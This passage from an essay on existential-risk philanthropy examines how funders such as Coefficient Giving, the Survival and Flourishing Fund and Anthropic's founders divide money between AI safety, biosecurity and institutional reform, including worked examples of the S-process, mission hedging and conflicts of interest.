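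This reasoning treats biological risk as constant until AGI arrives, but AI may increase it before then. If biological extinction risk rose fivefold, the increase that biosecurity experts forecast for large human-caused epidemics, it would be 75 basis points over the five years. AI would still be about 13 times as dangerous. If returns are logarithmic and a given percentage increase in spending removes the same share of either risk, biosecurity should then get about 7% of the combined money. At that ratio, a world that spends billions on AI safety should spend hundreds of millions on biosecurity. Some of that money could also reduce risk quickly, since a government can stockpile respirators much faster than it can reform a ministry.

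Coefficient Giving shares some of 80,000 Hours' beliefs but acts on them less fully. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. In 2025 the foundation set up a team to plan for that possibility, while its other AI teams hedge between earlier and later arrival dates. It has also more than doubled its biosecurity grants in each of the last two years.

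Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely, but a funder can favour AI safety without being confident that it will arrive soon. Suppose an urgent AI safety grant does 10 units of good if AGI arrives by 2030 and 1 unit if it arrives later, while a biosecurity grant does 3 units in either case. The AI grant is better on average if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above about 22%. Funders who put that chance at 30% and 80% should therefore both choose the AI grant, while one who puts it at 10% should choose biosecurity. None of them has a reason to divide the money just because the others disagree.

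The claim that few people work on AI safety is also becoming less true. Coefficient Giving alone is on course to commit nearly three times as much to the field in 2026 as in 2025. If other donors follow, the next dollar spent in it will do less good, even if AGI is close.

Some critics worry more about how hard it would be to reverse the decision. One accused 80,000 Hours of treating the comparison of causes as finished. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, replied that organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. A reader of the announcement, untanglerfish, suggested that the charity promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. A funder that puts nearly everything into AI could make a similar promise. To keep it, the funder would need a few people who still knew which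 biosecurity and institutional projects were worth funding.

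## How the largest funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of existential risk reduction, puts most of this money into AI but hasn't given up on biosecurity. Coefficient Giving published these totals in September 2026:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected for the full year |
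| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| AI dollars per biosecurity dollar | 5.6 | 5.4 | About 4.7, if biosecurity grants continue at the same pace |

Dividing the 2026 AI figure by the biosecurity figure gives a ratio of 6.7, but the AI figure covers the whole year and the biosecurity figure stops in September. If biosecurity grants continue at the same pace, they will reach about $210 million by December, and the ratio will fall to 4.7. A few large grants could still change it. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its $160 million grant to Resolution was about as large as all the biosecurity grants it had made so far in 2026.

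Biosecurity's share of the two combined budgets has stayed close to a sixth, while the total has grown about sixfold. In 2025 the two areas together received about two-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed. Most of the rest went to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

### Did anyone calculate the split?

A funder might choose stable shares if returns were logarithmic and other donors' spending grew at the same rate. But shares would also stay stable if two separate teams each found many more good grants and their donors agreed to pay for them. Coefficient Giving's published descriptions of its methods fit the second explanation better.

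In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Alexander Berger wrote that staff had tried to make the last dollar do equal good within each area and "sometimes across" areas. Some budget decisions still meant one fund gained what another lost. But nearly every fund had more money in 2026, and he wanted staff to spend less time on such trade-offs and more on creating new projects.

The letter, dated March 2026, also warned that AI giving might not increase much that year, because some teams would focus on starting organisations that could grow later. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit nearly three times as much to AI as in 2025. This quick change suggests that the supply of good proposals and the donors' willingness to spend mattered more than a planned share. The closest known example of a joint calculation came after FTX collapsed, when staff ranked past longtermist grants, and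 they used the ranking to set a funding bar rather than a budget for each area.

Berger has good reason to look beyond the last dollar, because a calculation can compare only grants that somebody has already thought of. Suppose the last $10 million in AI safety and the last $10 million in biosecurity each do 10 units of good. Moving money between them gains nothing. But if a grantmaker spends six months recruiting a founder whose project can turn $10 million into 50 units, funding that project instead does 40 more units of good. Berger says many of Coefficient Giving's best grants began with this kind of work.

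The foundation still has to decide whether its next grantmaker should work on AI or biosecurity, which is the same allocation problem applied to staff time instead of money. One person leads its grantmaking in both areas and so could compare them.

### Who pays for better institutions?

Coefficient Giving's September figures did not include totals for institutional improvement or AI policy. Its spending on institutions is hard to add up because it falls under several headings, including AI policy, biosecurity policy and research on forecasting. Its most visible effort to improve government is the $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, which promotes housing, scientific progress and economic growth. Matt Clancy, the economist who studied the dangers of faster science, leads the fund. It may well improve institutions, but its purpose is not to reduce existential risk.

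Larger sums come from foundations outside the longtermist movement. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes Humanity AI, a five-year programme that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched in October 2025. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. It averages $100 million a year, which makes it about five times the size of the Hewlett Foundation's initiative on new technologies.

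Much of that money will have little effect on extinction risk, including money for worthy aims such as protecting artists from competition with AI. But some of it may strengthen democratic oversight of AI companies, and a longtermist funder should count that part before concluding that nobody pays for institutional work.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Longview

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, divides its work into three programmes: curing diseases, "AI resilience", and support for charities and communities. AI resilience is the closest of the three to AI safety because it covers technical ways to reduce AI's risks. None of the programmes focuses mainly on biosecurity or better government. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board in September 2026. That month the foundation also announced projects on health data and AI forecasting for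 small farmers.

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. That implies the whole company is worth $500 billion, which was its valuation in October 2025, so the stake may now be worth much more. Spending 5% of $130 billion each year would provide $6.5 billion, over six times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The foundation promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience when OpenAI reorganised in 2025, but didn't say how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. Even a small part of that sum could change which AI grants other donors should make.

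Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool donations. It covers AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Its clients decide where their own money goes, so the overall split among these areas depends partly on who asks for its advice.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't need to set a budget for each cause. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and AI has received most of its money in recent years. It uses a method called the S-process, which builds the total for each cause out of judgements about individual applicants:

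1. Several evaluators read the applications. Each draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received any given amount.
2. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much she values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. A computer program picks the evaluator with the highest value on the funder's curves. It gives a small sum to the applicant with the highest value on that evaluator's curves, after counting what the applicant has already received. It repeats this until the money runs out.
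5. The funder reviews the result and makes the final decision.

Suppose a funder has $6 million and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so they take turns. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks successive millions would do.

| Evaluator and applicant | First million | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: AI laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Ana: DNA screening group | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
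| Ana: forecasting office | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: AI laboratory | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben: DNA screening group | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: forecasting office | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Ana gives her first million to the AI laboratory, and Ben gives his to DNA screening. Ana then gives the laboratory a second million. Ben thinks a second million for DNA screening would do 6 units of good and a first million for the forecasting office would do 7, so he chooses the office. In the last two turns, Ana gives the laboratory a third million and Ben gives DNA screening a second. The laboratory ends up with $3 million, the screening group with $2 million and the forecasting office with $1 million.

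If the funder had averaged the two evaluators' scores and funded the six $1 million increments with the highest averages, the laboratory would have received $4 million and the forecasting office nothing. Taking turns helps projects that one evaluator loves compete with projects that both moderately like. This is useful when specialists disagree about what works, but it also makes it easier for one evaluator's bad idea to get funded.

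The division between causes depends heavily on who the evaluators are. A panel of five AI researchers and one biologist will probably favour AI, even if everyone draws the curves honestly. The funder can correct for this by giving the biologist more weight, but then the funder is setting each cause's share herself.

The S-process creates a joint portfolio in the weaker sense, because all the applicants compete for one budget. It handles the stronger sense badly, because each curve depends only on how much money that applicant has received and can't show that a project would be worth more if another one were also funded. The evaluators have to notice such connections in discussion and adjust their curves by hand.

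### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons offers a similar process to more donors. Its developers had already built software through which the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Lightspeed Grants programme distributed over $100 million. Lightcone Commons has completed its first round of grants.

Donors can join a round without promising any money. They can read every application and almost every evaluation, simulate where their money would go, and leave if they dislike the result. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that have not applied. Donors pay a 5% fee, with two-fifths going to the evaluators and the rest to the platform. The organisers expected about $20 million in the first round, so the fee would come to about $400,000 for the evaluators and $600,000 for the platform.

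Lightcone Commons is also meant to reduce free riding among donors. Unlike investors, who want to back a promising company early while its shares are cheap, donors often prefer to wait, since somebody else may pay for the project and leave them more money for causes that only they care about. The platform makes donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much they give in the round. If one donor gives $8 million, another gives $2 million, and both want a $1 million project, they pay $800,000 and $200,000.

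This works only if donors are honest about what they want. If the smaller donor pretends not to value the project, the larger one pays for all of it and the smaller one saves $200,000. Donors who meet over repeated rounds have some reason to be honest, but the rule does not force them to be.

### The Future Fund

The Future Fund supported many causes with money from a single source. Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, perhaps as much as $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI, biological risks, relations between great powers, and institutions that help societies form accurate beliefs. It also gave budgets to more than a hundred outside grantmakers, so that funding for good projects would not depend on the opinions of a small staff.

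By September 2022 the fund had committed about $160 million. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not repay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned grantees that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

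Some organisations that had received money had to give it back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company. Other grantees had hired people or turned down jobs because of promises the fund could no longer keep.

The fund had spread its grants across causes and shared its decisions among a hundred people, but neither helped when its donors lost their money. A grantee can protect itself better by raising money from several unconnected donors and keeping enough in reserve to survive the loss of one. An Associated Press article carried by KSL reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Much of the next wave of money depends on the share prices of a few AI companies, so it will test whether they have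 learned this.

### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. A month earlier, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it had promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline.

Because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, it can give to charities, pay people directly, or do both. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might do is help workers who lose out because of AI. AI safety research will mostly stay inside Anthropic, because it has commercial value as well as public benefits, so the fund may add less to AI safety than its size suggests. Anthropic hasn't said whether any of the money will go to biosecurity or government reform.

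Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the company's stock-market filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that their recipients and timing are uncertain. Anthropic also matches its employees' pledges. It adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give and one for each that newer employees give, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's contribution at $53 billion, assuming a price of about $95 a share.

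An employee with the more generous match who gives $1 million in shares therefore directs a total of $4 million. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that effective altruist groups and AI safety research will receive much of this money. But some donors will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax benefit and let them recommend grants later, so the money may take years to reach a charity.

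The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and the Public Benefit Fund nearly 850 million. The table shows what their charitable commitments were worth at several share prices. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) gives the November low. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, gives the first day's close and the price on 30 November.

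| Occasion | Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round | About $59 | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| Offer price, 19 November | $83 | $112 billion | $71 billion |
| End of first day | $97 | $131 billion | $83 billion |
| Low on 25 November | $74 | $100 billion | $63 billion |
| 30 November | About $106 | $143 billion | $90 billion |

The founders' pledge lost about $32 billion on paper in four trading days, about 30 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. The pledge had more than recovered its value by the following Monday. If the price reaches $124.50 and the board adds the extra 2%, the Public Benefit Fund will be worth about $148 billion, just over twice its value at the offer price. So the fund grows faster than the company when shares rise past the threshold.

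Most of the donors can't sell much of their stock yet. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, but many must wait until the spring of 2027 to sell or give away the bulk of them. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that the founders can't sell most of their shares for 365 days. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from the same German site, lists further releases from 15 December onwards, including about 3 billion shares by 17 May 2027 at the latest. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the company's prospectus warns that such sales, or the expectation of them, could lower the share price.

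A charity therefore shouldn't hire people this winter on the strength of a founder's pledge.

### When funding depends on AI's success

There is a good argument for funding AI safety with AI shares. If AI improves quickly, it may become more dangerous, but AI companies will probably also become more valuable, so these donors will have more to spend when it is most needed. If progress stalls, they will have less to spend, but the problem will also be smaller. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this strategy "mission hedging".

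Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares, which are equally likely to rise to $160 million or fall to $40 million. The donor could instead hold $100 million in cash. The table compares the average good the donor can do in three cases, ignoring diminishing returns.

| Case | Good per million if shares rise | Good per million if shares fall | Average good from shares | Average good from cash |
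|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress raises both share prices and risk | 3 | 1 | 260 | 200 |
| The risk has nothing to do with share prices | 2 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Shares fall when AI becomes more dangerous | 1 | 3 | 140 | 200 |

Mission hedging depends on share prices rising with the danger. But an AI disaster could make share prices collapse just when the world needs more safety work. A reckless competitor could also take Anthropic's customers, which would lower Anthropic's share price while raising the risk. Share prices reflect expected profits, which can rise or fall without any change in the chance of a catastrophe.

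Biological risk is mostly unrelated to share prices, except for the part that AI creates. In that case, with diminishing returns, unpredictable funding is worse than steady funding with the same average, because the weak grants a funder adds in good years do not make up for the strong ones it drops in bad years. A laboratory that loses half its staff in a bad year also can't rebuild as soon as the market recovers. A funder that supports all three causes should therefore try to pay for biosecurity and institutions from steadier assets and let its AI budget fluctuate more.

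Holding shares in several AI companies would help only a little. Shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell along with Anthropic's on the day after Anthropic listed. The OpenAI Foundation depends on the same industry, and Coefficient Giving's main donors have put their own Anthropic stake into a non-profit. If investors lose faith in AI, several of the largest sources of existential risk funding could shrink at the same time.

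### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic's founders say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they also profit from the company's success. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company's prospectus lists existential risk to society among the dangers of its business, and that Anthropic can't promise its efforts to reduce the risk will work. The NDTV opinion article *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* puts each founder's wealth at about $20 billion and argues that even founders who sincerely want safe AI have a huge financial interest in the company's growth.

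Giving the money away does not remove the conflict of interest. Suppose independent researchers are about to publish a finding that would reduce Anthropic's share price by 5%. At $83 a share, the finding would cost the Public Benefit Fund about $3.5 billion and the founders' pledges about $5.6 billion. A donor who wants nothing for herself might still decide that the world would be better off with $9 billion more for charity than with one critical report. Because her intentions are good, this conflict could be harder to notice than one driven by greed.

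The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem because it appoints OpenAI's board. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), the chairman, Bret Taylor, says the non-profit's resources will grow with the company and presents this as an advantage. But if the foundation made OpenAI delay a dangerous model, and the delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation's stake would lose $13 billion at the October 2025 price.

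Anthropic's protections include a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can elect most of its directors, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Sataua notes that a founder can stay in that company after giving away 98% of his shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who also evaluated grants for Lightcone Commons, thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which he describes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

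Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This stops the fund from buying influence over the company's regulators, but also from paying for campaigns to require DNA screening or tests of AI models, so other donors will have to fund those campaigns.

Donors can reduce the conflict by selling their shares and giving the cash to an independent foundation, but they would lose the benefits of mission hedging. For investigations of AI companies, independence is worth that loss, because nobody will trust an investigator whose budget rises with the company's share price. A donor who has to keep her shares can at least commit several years of cash funding to such an investigator in advance, with no right to withdraw it.

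### Should a few donors decide?

Existential risk affects everyone, but a small number of rich people choose which work to fund. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that the study of existential risk relied too much on a narrow set of moral and technological beliefs that most people do not share. They wanted a wider range of researchers and a larger role for the public in deciding which risks humanity should take.

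In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich complains more broadly that large foundations have public influence, but voters can't remove their leaders and customers can't take their money elsewhere. Taxpayers often subsidise these foundations too. If a donor gives $100 million and saves $35 million in tax, she has in effect chosen how to spend $35 million of public revenue.

One reply is that distributing the money equally might be fairer but may provide no protection at all. When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the offer price, each person in the world would get less than $9, and because of free riding, hardly anyone would spend it on preventing extinction.

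Reich also defends foundations when they pay for long, uncertain experiments that governments and companies avoid. Foundations can do this because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders. The public can then decide through its government whether to adopt the experiments that work. His argument applies to a donor who pays for a trial of wastewater monitoring, or who develops DNA-screening software that a government later makes compulsory. If officials reject the idea, the donor has done little to limit anyone else's choices.

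His defence is weaker when the public gets no later chance to decide. A grant that helps an AI company grow, as the 2017 grant to OpenAI may have done, can expose people to a risk they never accepted. A donor can also shape a public decision before it reaches the voters. If one foundation has trained and paid most of the specialists on a subject, a minister who asks several of them for independent advice may hear much the same view from each.

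Public distrust can also make the grants less effective. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism and that a former official mocked views on charity that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei expressed in 2010. Officials who see a safety proposal as one rich faction's project may reject it whatever its merits.

Donors could publish their reasons, fund some of their critics, and let people outside the movement control part of the budget. Suppose a foundation that gives $1 billion a year lets a panel of randomly chosen citizens distribute 5% of it. If the panel's grants did half as much good per dollar as the foundation's average grant, the foundation would lose 2.5% of its impact. That is a small loss for learning whether people who did not choose this field would divide the money differently. But the donors would still control the other $950 million,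 so critics who object to private power over public risks would have little reason to be satisfied.
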